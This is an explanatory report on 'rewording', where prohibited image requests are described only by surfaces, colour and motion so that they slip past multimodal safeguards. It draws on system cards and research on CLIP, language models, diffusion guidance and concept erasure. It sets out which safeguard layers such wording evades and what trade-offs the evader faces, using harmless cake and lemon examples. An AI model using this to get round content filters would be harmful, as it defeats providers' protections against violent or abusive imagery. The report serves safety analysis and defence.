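# Harmful image requests reworded as texture, motion and colour: why multimodal safeguards miss them and what catches them

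## What does it mean to describe a harmful picture in harmless words?

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer these programs to the public forbid certain pictures, such as graphic violence, sexual images of real people and extremist propaganda, and build safeguards to enforce the ban. Some safeguards judge a prompt by its wording. But a user can sometimes describe a prohibited scene only by what a camera would register, such as liquids, surfaces, movement and colour, without naming what makes it prohibited. This report calls that rewording. The request then looks harmless to any person or program that judges it by its words, but the picture may still be harmful.

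Suppose a provider forbids pictures of birthday cakes, and a user who wants one asks for a low white cylinder with a soft, ridged surface and a ring of small yellow lights wavering above it. The user has changed what the words name while trying to keep what the picture shows the same. If this works, the picture shows a birthday cake, though the prompt never mentions one. The viewer's feelings are tied less closely to either the words or the content of the picture. A picture in party colours can cheer someone up with no cake in it, and a technical drawing of a cake may stir no feeling in anyone. A violating image is a generated picture that breaks the provider's policy, whatever the prompt said. Content policies mostly concern what a picture shows and in what context, so upsetting someone is not enough to make a picture a violating image.

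### The systems

A plain image generator takes text, and sometimes an input image, and returns a picture. DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in April 2022, is an example. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text; it might describe a photograph or say who is in it. Many current products combine the two, and how they do so affects what information a safeguard can use.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), its published account of the model's risks and safeguards, describes a product in which the user talks to a chat model, GPT-4. GPT-4 then writes the prompt for the image generator, DALL·E 3. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to fill in detail when the user's request is vague, so DALL·E 3 may work from text the user never wrote.

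The image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 is built into the chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with DALL·E 3, a diffusion model, which, in outline, starts from visual noise and cleans it up step by step. The newer generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model produces a sentence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the company trained it on images and text together, and users can refine a picture over several turns. A safeguard may therefore have to judge a conversation rather than a single sentence.

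### One request and the checks it meets

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from a training set of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. This filtering happens before anyone types a request, so it doesn't depend on how the request is worded. But it is blunt, and for DALL·E 3 OpenAI replaced the broad filters with narrower ones, partly because women were over-represented in the sexual images that the broad filters removed.

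A prompt filter is a classifier that judges a request before the system generates anything. A blocklist is a simpler tool that compares the text with a list of forbidden terms, and the cake request contains none because it describes a white cylinder. A trained text classifier does better because it scores the whole message, but it still has only the description of a cylinder to go on. DALL·E 3 used both. More recent filters try to infer the purpose behind the words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a multimodal safety model that the company trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as about policy. A filter like that might well work out that a white cylinder with a ring of small lights on top is a cake.

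The chat model can also decline a request itself. Here, "refusal" means only this trained decision by the model, not a block by a separate filter. The model can use the whole conversation, including anything the user said before mentioning cylinders. In the GPT-4o product, refusal comes first, and prompt blocking happens only after the chat model has called the image tool. Company documents use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists "upstream refusals", but safety classifiers make those decisions, so they count as prompt filtering here.

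When a chat model rewrites the prompt, the rewriting is also a safeguard. DALL·E 3 used it partly to replace the names of public figures with general descriptions. With an early version of the system, OpenAI found that the generator sometimes drew the famous person anyway from a rewritten prompt that gave only a profession and a setting, so the safeguard's own rewording let prohibited content through. The company then added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures. Rewriting might also help with the cake example, if the chat model infers what the user wants and writes "cake" into the new prompt, where a filter can find it.

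Some checks act while the picture is being generated. DALL·E 3 had one for sexually suggestive images, which OpenAI calls racy. When a classifier detected such an image in the output, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag that made the diffusion process use the classifier to steer away from images that would trigger it. This technique, called classifier guidance, works on the emerging image, so harmless wording doesn't hide the content from it. OpenAI reports that it could "nudge" borderline cases towards something more appropriate, but in those cases nobody had asked for a racy picture. The system card has no figures on how well the technique works when the prompt itself steers the generator towards a prohibited scene.

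The last safeguard is the output check, in which a classifier or model judges the finished picture before the user sees it. DALL·E 3's version used an image encoder called CLIP, which converts a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for related items), and a small second model that turned those numbers into a safety score. It judged only the picture, so it made no difference if the prompt had described a cake as a cylinder. For GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reasoning model that it had trained on its content policies. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2* card lists frames, audio transcripts and descriptions of the output scene among the things its classifiers inspect. The scene descriptions are useful because they turn the output back into words, and nobody had a motive to make those words sound harmless. Output checks can also miss things. OpenAI found that its DALL·E 3 classifier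 had trouble with pictures in which only a small region was offensive, so it built training images with a small pasted-in patch to correct this.

### Visual synonyms and their relatives

The idea of using harmless words to describe a forbidden image is about as old as public image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recounts that DALL·E 2 came with filters on its training data, prompts and outputs. A newsletter post titled *DALL·E 2*, written while the model still had a waiting list, summarised OpenAI's findings about its risks and used the phrase "visual synonyms" for wordings that got suggestive pictures past the block on violence and nudity.

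The best-known definition of a "visual synonym" comes from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card of October 2023. The card defines it as a benign word or phrase that can be used to get a picture the company would want to moderate, such as "red liquid" instead of "blood". For this example, the card cites a 2012 paper by Gavves, Snoek and Smeulders, which is about retrieving photographs of landmarks rather than content moderation.

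A picture of red liquid can look just like a picture of blood, even though most red liquids are not blood. A text classifier must therefore either allow the broader phrase or block harmless requests that use it, such as one for a painting of a glass of juice. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and show the need for several layers of safeguards.

This is modest evidence, though. The passage appears in a part of the card about racy content, although the example concerns gore, and the tests that follow cover racy images, public figures and demographic bias. The card gives no figures for how often the red-liquid substitution worked or how many such pictures the output classifier caught. It documents that testers found the weakness in early versions and that the company took it seriously.

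A visual synonym replaces one term. In the cake case, "white cylinder" would replace "cake", while the party, the candles and the child at the table would stay in plain words. When a whole scene is reworded, nothing in the request names the forbidden subject, so the arrangement of the parts has to convey it. The DALL·E 3 card has no separate term for this. The closest category in the later literature comes from *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), which describes a competition where members of the public wrote innocent-looking prompts and reported the unsafe pictures that came back. The organisers asked participants to label their strategy, and the options included visual synonyms and the "unsafe combination of safe concepts". A reworded scene mostly fits the second label, though it may contain a few visual synonyms.

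Findings about single words may not apply to whole scenes. Describing a full scene only by its surfaces gives the generator more chances to make a mistake, such as producing a lampshade instead of a cake. It also gives a careful reader more clues. It would be hard to guess "cake" from "white cylinder" alone, but fairly easy if the description also included the ridged surface and the ring of lights.

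Two related terms, spurious content and unsolicited content, differ from rewording in that the user need not intend to get an objectionable picture. Spurious content is OpenAI's category from the testing of DALL·E 2. Quaye and colleagues quote its definition: content that a model generates in response to a prompt "that is not itself explicit or suggestive". The DALL·E 3 card calls this unsolicited content and distinguishes it from visual synonyms, where the wording is also benign but the user wants the picture that the policy forbids.

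Quaye and colleagues call a prompt "implicitly adversarial" if it reads as safe but leads a model to produce an unsafe image for reasons that are not obvious. They describe such prompts as closely aligned with spurious content. But their participants were looking for these failures, and the paper's listed strategies include the visual synonym, which OpenAI's card treats as deliberate. The term therefore covers both accidental and deliberate cases. This doesn't matter for an output check, which needs to block the same picture either way. It does matter for measuring how well deliberate rewording works, because a count of implicitly adversarial prompts can include accidental cases too.

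People can disagree about whether a prompt reads as safe. Quaye and colleagues checked their professional raters by mixing in examples with known answers. The raters agreed with those answers 92% of the time on whether a picture was safe and 82% of the time on whether a prompt was. The researchers attributed the gap to the text judgements being more subjective.

### When a rewording has really worked

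A report that a reworded prompt defeated a safeguard describes a real failure only if three things are true. The request must pass, which in a finished product means that it gets through every layer, including the output check, and the user receives a picture. The picture must recognisably show the prohibited scene. It must also break the provider's policy as it stood at the time. It helps to check each condition separately, because a result can meet any one of them and fail the others.

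Whether a prompt passes the filter is the easiest result to measure and the least informative. If the cylinder prompt passes and the generator returns a lampshade, the filter has made no mistake that matters. OpenAI had a related problem when it built its racy-image classifier. To get training labels cheaply, the company ran a text classifier over the prompts and labelled each picture safe or unsafe based on its prompt. The labels were unreliable because prompts that the text classifier flagged could still produce safe pictures. When the company relabelled the data with the help of a tool that scored the pictures themselves, the share of acceptable images that the image classifier wrongly flagged fell from 16.9% to 9.6% on one benchmark, while the share of bad images it caught hardly changed. Those errors involved alarming prompts that produced harmless pictures, rather than the reverse,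 but they still show that the verdict on a prompt can be a poor proxy for the content of an image.

OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that had looked likely to produce a public figure and ran them through the launch version of DALL·E 3. The chat model refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest, more than a third of the total, produced a picture without one. Only roughly one in fifty of the requests that passed therefore gave the prohibited result. This is surely partly because the chat model had rewritten the prompts, so the figure should not be read as a general rate. But a tester who checked only whether a picture came back would have counted all the harmless pictures as failures too.

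A prompt written with harmful intent does not always produce a harmful picture. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts it had designed to produce violating images. A grader model judged each of the 3,112 resulting pictures ten times, and its consensus was that 685 of them (22%) broke the policy. That count includes any pictures that the safeguards would have caught. In the product's thinking mode, where OpenAI has trained the model to turn such requests into acceptable ones, the share was 6.7%. If a tester had sent the same 3,112 prompts through a filter that stopped nothing and counted each one that passed as a safeguard failure, the report would have listed 3,112 failures, even though only 685 of the pictures broke the policy.

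Recognition is harder to pin down because someone has to look at the picture. *Adversarial Nibbler* uses a sensible procedure in which the participant chooses an unsafe picture, then rewrites the prompt in plain words to describe what the picture shows. If an honest caption for the cylinder picture is "a birthday cake with candles", the picture shows that scene. The procedure's weakness is that the participant knows what she was hoping to find. It would be stricter to give the picture to someone who had never read the prompt. OpenAI's test for public figures came closer to this, using a classifier to find faces, a VLM to identify them and people to review the answers.

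Company evaluations tend not to measure recognition. The ChatGPT Images 2.5 card, for example, sorts outcomes into safe pictures, blocked pictures and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. That is reasonable for a provider, who wants to stop a violating image whether or not it is the one the user had in mind. But it means an unsafe picture unrelated to the requested scene is counted together with a successful rewording.

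Whether a picture violates policy depends partly on its context. OpenAI generally allows GPT-4o to depict violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, but aims to stop it from producing photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts". A reworded scene that comes out as a loose painting might therefore be recognisable but allowed. In that case the rewording evaded no rule, because the user could have asked for the picture in plain words.

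Policies also change. OpenAI tried to prevent any image of a public figure in its DALL·E series, but with GPT-4o it began to allow images of adult public figures, subject to its other rules and an opt-out. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company's lead on model behaviour described the change as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Many of the pictures that counted as failures in the 2023 test would presumably have been acceptable eighteen months later, so a success rate for rewording means little unless the reader knows which policy the graders applied.

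### A picture of it, or text about it

So far the output has been a picture. When a VLM answers in text, the same subject matter does different damage, and sometimes none.

A picture can do harm when people see it or believe it is real. OpenAI's concerns about GPT-4o's image generator included altered photographs that harm the people in them, and in its 2026 cards it singles out heightened realism, which allows more convincing deepfakes. A paragraph with the same content would make poor fake evidence because no one would mistake it for a photograph. Legitimate users, such as blind readers or people cataloguing a news archive, often need an accurate description of a violent photograph. Text does the most harm when it contains instructions, false claims about a real person, or encouragement to cause harm.

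The boundary is not sharp, because pictures can contain text and diagrams. OpenAI tried to get ChatGPT Images 2.0 to produce images, such as infographics, that would help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert assessed the results at the company's request and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to be potentially useful. For the next version, OpenAI had the model write its working and answers to test questions inside an image, and graded only the answers. In cases like these, the harm comes from the information written or drawn in the picture. Rewording a request in terms of colour, texture and motion is badly suited to producing that kind of harm, because a recipe described by its colours and surfaces loses its quantities. Such wording might preserve a scene, so its danger lies chiefly in what the finished picture depicts.

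The three tests need some adjustment for text. Suppose a VLM receives the sentence about the cylinder and replies that it sounds like a birthday cake. The prohibited scene is now recognisable in the output, but this is not a failure, because the model has identified the scene as a prompt filter should. If it then writes a long, admiring description of the cake, a text policy may or may not prohibit it. But in a combined system that description can become the prompt for the image generator, as GPT-4's text did for DALL·E 3, and it must then be judged under the picture policy, even if it was harmless as text.

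## How can a description call up a picture it never names?

A request for a low white cylinder with a ring of small yellow lights can produce a birthday cake because image generators learn from captioned pictures, where a thing's look and its name repeatedly appear together. A program that has learned this connection can get from the look to the thing without the name. Embedding models such as CLIP are rather bad at this, while large language models are good at it when the description amounts to a definition. An image generator may not need to identify the thing at all, since it can produce a picture of it just by drawing the listed features.

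### Learning which words go with which pictures

CLIP, which DALL·E 3's output check used to turn pictures into embeddings, also has a text encoder that does the same for captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training it on 400 million pairs of images and text. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a caption directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If v is the picture's embedding and t is the caption's, then

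cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, so that only their directions count. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A picture at (4, 3) and a caption at (3, 4) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A caption at (−3, 4) has a similarity of 0 to the same picture.

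CLIP's training is contrastive, which means that it works by comparing true pairs with false ones. The training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions, computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that each picture scores highest with its own caption. For picture number i, it tries to make this quantity small:

−log [ exp(τ cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

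The sum is over all captions in the batch, and τ is a scaling factor that exaggerates the differences between them. A second term compares each caption with all the pictures in the same way. The CLIP paper reports that this objective made training four times as efficient as predicting the words of the caption.

Captions end up near each other because training pulls them towards similar pictures, not because it compares them directly. Suppose one web page shows a lemon captioned "lemon" and another shows a similar lemon captioned "a yellow fruit with a dimpled skin". The image encoder gives the two pictures similar embeddings, and each caption moves towards its own picture. If both captions come within 30 degrees of the same point, they can be at most 60 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Looser matches allow the captions to be further apart, and a caption that fits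 many kinds of picture lies somewhere between all of them. A list of an object's visible attributes can therefore land near the object's name, but this isn't guaranteed.

A generator and a safeguard from different makers may have learned much the same connections, because both could have picked up CLIP's associations through their training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that LAION-2B, a widely used public collection of two billion captioned pictures, contains only pairs that passed a filter based on CLIP.

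### Recognising an object from its description

The usual way to classify a picture with CLIP is to compare it with the name of each category and choose the closest. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, tried comparing it with descriptions instead. They asked the language model GPT-3 which visible features would help to distinguish each category in a photo. For a hen, these might include a beak and feathers. They then scored category c for picture x as the average match over its list of descriptors, D(c):

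s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x), summed over every descriptor d in D(c)

Here φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity score for descriptor d and picture x. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, rose from 58.5% to 63.0% with the smallest CLIP model tested.

The descriptions still contained the category name, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a description can stand in for a name. CLIP scored text of the form "hen, which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick had a sensible reason to include the name, since a "long tail" is a different length on a mouse than on an elephant. But including it makes it unclear how much descriptors such as the beak contributed. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptors with random words and characters, kept the names, and got about the same accuracy. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*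 (2023) found that changing the adjectives in descriptions lowered performance by about 4 percentage points at most, while removing the category names lowered it by up to 40.5.

In the most informative test, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) deleted the category names from Menon and Vondrick's descriptors, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%, so the descriptors carry some information, but far less than the name.

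Part of the trouble is that GPT-3 wrote its descriptors without seeing any pictures. It described strawberries as red, for example, but one of the test sets contains only colourless drawings. Gare and colleagues scored attributes against real pictures and kept the five best for each category, which raised accuracy to 19.4% with GPT-3's own attributes and 23.8% with a larger pool. When they lifted the limit of five and gave more weight to the most characteristic attributes, accuracy reached 45.5%, compared with the 55.3% that CLIP gets from names alone. So attributes can identify a thing quite well if there are enough of them and they suit the pictures. A person rewording a prompt has room for only a few, and has to choose them without these scores.

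How the description is written also matters. Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, compared flowing descriptions of a whole object with terse ones that each gave a single part and attribute. These are their results for the largest standard CLIP model they tested:

| Pictures of | Name only | Flowing description, no name | Terse description, no name |
|---|---|---|---|
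| Dogs | 65.6% | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Pets | 87.9% | 49.0% | 17.1% |
| Cars | 72.1% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Birds | 62.6% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Food | 78.7% | 65.0% | 40.4% |

*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports a similar drop on pets, from 88% to 15%. Food probably does best because dishes differ a lot in colour and shape, whereas most cars have the same parts in the same places.

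These tests demand fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, which makes them harder than recognising a reworded request, where a prompt filter may only need to tell a cake from a lampshade. But they are also easier in one way, because Baron and colleagues replaced each name they removed with a broader one. Their description of a rhinoceros auklet still included the word "bird", which a thorough rewording would also hide.

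In one test in Menon and Vondrick's paper, descriptions clearly worked better than names. The test added pictures of the word game Wordle and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, to the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet test set. Both became famous after CLIP was trained. Searching by name put none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures in the top ten results, while searching by GPT-3's descriptions found all of them. The test was tiny, with five pictures per category according to the paper, though the 10% figure implies at least ten. Still, it shows that a description can find pictures of something whose name the model never learned.

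A description can also call up the wrong picture. A search for a lion with "tawny or golden fur" returned two Chow Chow dogs among its top ten pictures, even though the search text contained the word "lion". A search for a jaguar described as a large, stocky cat favoured stock photographs.

### Naming the thing from its definition

CLIP compresses a whole description into one embedding. A language model can relate the parts of a description to one another before it answers, and it is much better at identifying what is being described. Researchers measure this ability with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model receives a definition and must supply the word.

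In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 15 language models this task, using 1,854 concrete objects. They showed each model a few descriptions paired with words before giving it a new description, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word or a listed synonym. On a separate set of 200 descriptions written by people, LLaMA2-13B got 74% right, compared with 43% for an older model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task. When the team scrambled the word order in the descriptions, performance fell by 18%, which suggests that the models use sentence structure as well as individual words.

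Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with a larger model, LLaMA3-70B, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. It gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check whether the model was just looking up a stored phrase, the researchers showed it the test description paired with a wrong label. The model copied the label at first, but moved towards the right word as they added correct examples for other objects. That is hard to explain if the model only matched descriptions to words one at a time.

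These scores overstate how well the models handle rewording, because the descriptions were close to dictionary definitions. "A domesticated descendant of the wolf" identifies a dog without describing anything visible about it. Descriptions in ordinary conversation are often vaguer. One example in the 2024 paper is a hiker who glimpsed sharp spikes vanishing into the woods. The animal could be a hedgehog or a porcupine, but not a sea urchin.

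Some evidence also suggests that language models are weakest on the features that rewording relies on. Another test in the 2025 paper used the model's internal representations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were 52.4% accurate, against an estimated ceiling of 67.7%, and failed most often when people had relied on colour or texture. The researchers suggest that text may be a poor source of this information. The test measured judgements of similarity rather than naming, but its results are a reason not to assume that the 89.5% figure would hold for a description made up only of surface features.

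A VLM has also learned from pictures, which may help. Baron and colleagues gave models photographs of birds and six statements about each, such as that its wings were red, green or purple, with one correct. CLIP averaged 38% on colour and 23% on shape, where guessing would give about 17%. GPT-4-vision, an early VLM, scored 72% and 81%. The models were given the picture, so this was the reverse of naming a thing from a description, but it shows that a VLM can connect words for colour and shape to what they look like much better than CLIP can.

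A VLM that receives the cake request as text works much like the language models in the reverse dictionary task. It produces its answer piece by piece, and each detail in the description makes some continuations more probable. After it has processed the ridged surface and the ring of lights, "cake" may be the most probable noun.

### From words to a picture

An image generator can draw an object without producing its name at any stage. *TRACE* (2025) explains that in a diffusion model, a text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, which the model uses at many of its noise-removing steps through cross-attention. For each region of the unfinished picture, cross-attention calculates how relevant each piece of the prompt is and mixes in information from the relevant pieces. "Yellow" can therefore affect the colour of one region while "ridged" affects the texture of another, even if no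 word in the prompt names the object.

Many generators also amplify the effect of the text. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for this. At each step the model makes two estimates of how to change the picture, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. The program then combines them:

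guided estimate = estimate without prompt + λ × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. If the model would give some region a yellowness of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, and λ is 3, the guided value is 0.8. The program repeats this at every step, so a small shift toward yellow can grow large.

The listed attributes also lead an image generator to add unlisted ones. If most yellow, dimpled, oval things in the training pictures were lemons, then the most probable way to finish a half-formed yellow, dimpled oval is to add the rest of a lemon, perhaps including an unrequested stalk and leaf. The cake may appear with a plate and a table for the same reason. The autoregressive generator in GPT-4o can add unrequested details too, because it fits each new piece to the ones before.

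*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether descriptions can replace names for 50 famous characters from films, cartoons and games. An open image generator produced a recognisable likeness of about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them, and about 48% when the prompt described them in around 60 words without the name. GPT-4V, a VLM, judged the likenesses with an accuracy of 82.5%.

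So on this test a full description was about four fifths as effective as a name, a much smaller loss than in the CLIP experiments. But famous characters are an easy case, because they appear in a great many pictures and wear nearly the same distinctive costume in each. Violent scenes have no standard look, so the 48% figure should not be applied to them.

### A lemon in three steps

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to see how a description narrows down what it might refer to. Suppose that an unnamed object is a lemon, a tennis ball, a banana or a rubber duck, and that each is equally likely at the start. The rule says that

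P(object | description) = P(description | object) × P(object) / P(description)

Each object's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by how well the description fits it, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. The figures below for how well each description fits are invented for the example.

| Object | "Yellow" | "Waxy, dimpled skin" | "Pointed at both ends" |
|---|---|---|---|
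| Lemon | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tennis ball | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Banana | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rubber duck | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

All four objects start at 25%, so the starting probabilities cancel out and only the fits matter. The fits for "yellow" add up to 3.60, which makes the lemon's share 0.95/3.60, or 26%, so the word barely helps us identify the object.

Multiplying each figure in the first column by the one next to it adds the second clue. This gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 for the lemon, 0.04 for the tennis ball, 0.09 for the banana and 0.019 for the duck, so the lemon's share of the total rises to 84%. After the third clue, the lemon has 0.532, the banana 0.045 and the other two almost nothing, which raises the lemon's share to 92%.

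| Object | At the start | After "yellow" | After "waxy, dimpled skin" | After "pointed at both ends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 25% | 26% | 84% | 92% |
| Tennis ball | 25% | 22% | 4% | under 1% |
| Banana | 25% | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Rubber duck | 25% | 26% | 2% | under 1% |

The skin contributes most to identifying the lemon, because a waxy, dimpled skin fits a lemon eight times as well as it fits a banana. With only "yellow" and "pointed at both ends", the lemon would reach just 59%. This may be partly why Gare and colleagues gained so much by choosing attributes more carefully, because a true description helps little if it is equally true of everything else.

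For simplicity, the example treats the clues as independent once the object is fixed, although features tend to occur together. It also allows only four answers, whereas a real system would have to leave some probability for other objects, such as a quince. Generators and language models do not perform this calculation explicitly, but training on captioned pictures or on text rewards them for getting such probabilities roughly right.

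### What concealment costs

A person who rewords a request therefore gives up some control over the picture. "Something yellow" hides the lemon almost perfectly, but a generator that followed the probabilities above would draw a lemon only about one time in four. To make a lemon likely, the user has to add clues that fit a lemon and little else, and those clues also let anyone who reads the prompt work out that it means a lemon. He and colleagues' results show this loss of control, since omitting the characters' names reduced the share that appeared from about 60% to 48%, even with long descriptions.

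A user can make up some of this loss by trying again. If each attempt has a 26% chance of producing a lemon, four independent attempts have a 71% chance of producing at least one. Repetition helps much less against a system with an output check, because every new picture is checked too.

Leaving the thing unnamed loses the least when a lookalike will do, as in OpenAI's example of red liquid for blood. The generator can draw exactly what the prompt asks for, even if neither the prompt nor the image specifies which liquid it is. Only the rest of the scene can show that, and the liquid becomes easier to identify as the user describes more of the scene.

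The other consequence is that a safeguard can make the same inference as the generator if it has learned the same connections. Three clues that are enough for the generator to produce a lemon are also enough for a safeguard to identify a lemon as the likely subject. The experiments suggest that the choice of safeguard matters a great deal. One that compares the prompt's embedding with the names of forbidden subjects may miss a short list of attributes, because CLIP performs poorly without names. A language model asked to describe the picture the prompt would produce should do much better, although none of these experiments limited the descriptions to colour, texture and motion. Later sections cover how well such safeguards work and why a model that could make the inference may still fail to refuse.

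Even a safeguard that infers perfectly from the clues may reasonably reach a different result from the generator, because it starts from different odds. If only 1% of the requests a service receives are for lemons and the other three objects get 33% each, the same three clues raise the probability of a lemon to 26% rather than 92%, and a banana becomes the most likely object. When the forbidden subject is rare among real requests, a prompt can therefore produce it fairly often and still leave a well-informed safeguard uncertain, although checking the finished picture removes much of that uncertainty.

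### Removing a concept by its name

Concept erasure, a form of machine unlearning, tries to make a generator unable to draw a forbidden thing at all. This is difficult because the model draws that thing using abilities it needs for other pictures. To draw a lemon, for example, it uses its ability to draw yellow things, dimpled things and ovals with pointed ends. Breaking the link between the word "lemon" and the fruit leaves those abilities in place, so a description can still produce a lemon. Weakening them enough to stop the description from working would also make the model worse at drawing bananas and golf balls.

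*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. A developer can remove particular pictures from the training data and train a new model from scratch, at great expense. But "Spiderman" is a pattern spread over many pictures, and the new model may still be able to put it together from the remaining data. To rule that out, the developer might have to remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and human figures.

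One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, even though its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. The data did include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World.

Removing knowledge from a model is so difficult that many methods only suppress it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, explains that true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and can make the model less useful. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for image generators in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Some methods steer the model away from a concept when the prompt asks for it and may leave the underlying knowledge intact, while others make the model less able to produce the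 concept at all.

If a model doesn't draw a concept when asked for it by name, that is poor evidence that it has lost the concept. Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from an open image generator. When they asked for an erased concept by name, a classifier found it in fewer than 5% of the pictures, whichever method they had used, but some of the concepts came back when they tested the models in other ways. With the method that did least damage to unrelated concepts, one of these tests brought the erased concept back in 71% of pictures. The two most thorough methods held up much better, but the classifier then recognised unrelated concepts in only about half of the pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for the gentlest methods. These tests were designed to find leftover knowledge and were more forceful than an ordinary description, so we can't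 infer from them how often plain rewording would succeed.

Erasing a subject by name can interfere with other safeguards. One common safeguard uses negative prompts, which are lists of unwanted subjects. At each step, the system works out which way those words would push the picture and pushes it the other way. Shin and colleagues found that this works poorly on a generator that has already unlearned the subject, because the words no longer push the picture in a clear direction. At one setting, the unlearned model avoided nudity on 72% of a set of adversarial prompts. Adding negative prompts left that figure at 72% with one method and lowered it to 68% with another. When the researchers replaced the words with an embedding derived from example pictures, the figures rose to 99% and 96%, but the results looked less like what the original generator would have drawn.

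For violence, negative prompts did help at the same setting, raising the share of safe pictures from 61% to 76% or 79%. The embedding derived from pictures again did better, raising it to 88% and 95%. In both cases, the model still had a usable representation of the subject after naming it had largely stopped working.

A product also needs to be able to recognise what it forbids. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter can block Spiderman only if it can recognise him, and it probably learned to do so from pictures of Spiderman. A company could in principle erase a subject from its generator and keep it in its output check. If it erased the subject from both, the check could not identify any picture of the subject that a description still produced.

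## Do colour, texture and motion carry the emotional force of a scene?

Experiments on how people respond to pictures suggest that they react mostly to what they recognise, and that surface features matter chiefly because they make recognition possible. This gives little support to the claim that rewording keeps a scene's full emotional intensity because viewers react primarily to colour, texture and movement. A description of surfaces might still evoke the feeling that goes with an object if it makes a generator draw that object without naming it.

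"Intensity" can describe the prompt, the picture or the viewer's reaction, and the claim is more plausible for some of these than for others. Suppose a birthday cake has fallen face down on a kitchen floor. A prompt that calls this heartbreaking uses emotive wording. The picture may be striking, with hard light and a white smear on black tiles. A viewer may be distressed to recognise the smear as somebody's birthday cake. Each kind of intensity can occur without the others. A sentimental prompt can produce a dull picture, a bold abstract painting can be striking without upsetting anyone, and a dim, badly framed snapshot of the cake may still upset the person who baked it.

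### Measuring what a picture makes people feel

Psychologists usually record the feeling as two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how strong it is, from calm to excited). A sleeping baby and a winning goal might be equally pleasant, but the goal is more arousing. Distress is unpleasant and highly arousing. In many experiments, people rate their feelings with the Self-Assessment Manikin, which has a row of simple cartoon figures for each scale. Because it uses no words, it suits young children and speakers of different languages.

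Researchers also share sets of pictures with average ratings, which makes their experiments easier to compare. *Global Image Properties Predict Ratings of Affective Pictures* (Redies, Grebenkina and colleagues, 2020) analysed five of these sets. One of the most widely used is the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), whose 1,182 colour pictures range from landscapes and everyday objects to erotica, war photographs and mutilated bodies. The Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) has 1,356 photographs of people, faces, animals, objects and landscapes.

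The relationship between valence and arousal varies between picture sets. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together perfectly, −1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means no such link. The correlation between valence and arousal was −0.24 in IAPS, so unpleasant pictures were only slightly more arousing. It was −0.92 in a set of pictures of disgusting things and about zero in OASIS, a general set. The claim that a picture has kept its "intensity" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which rating is meant.

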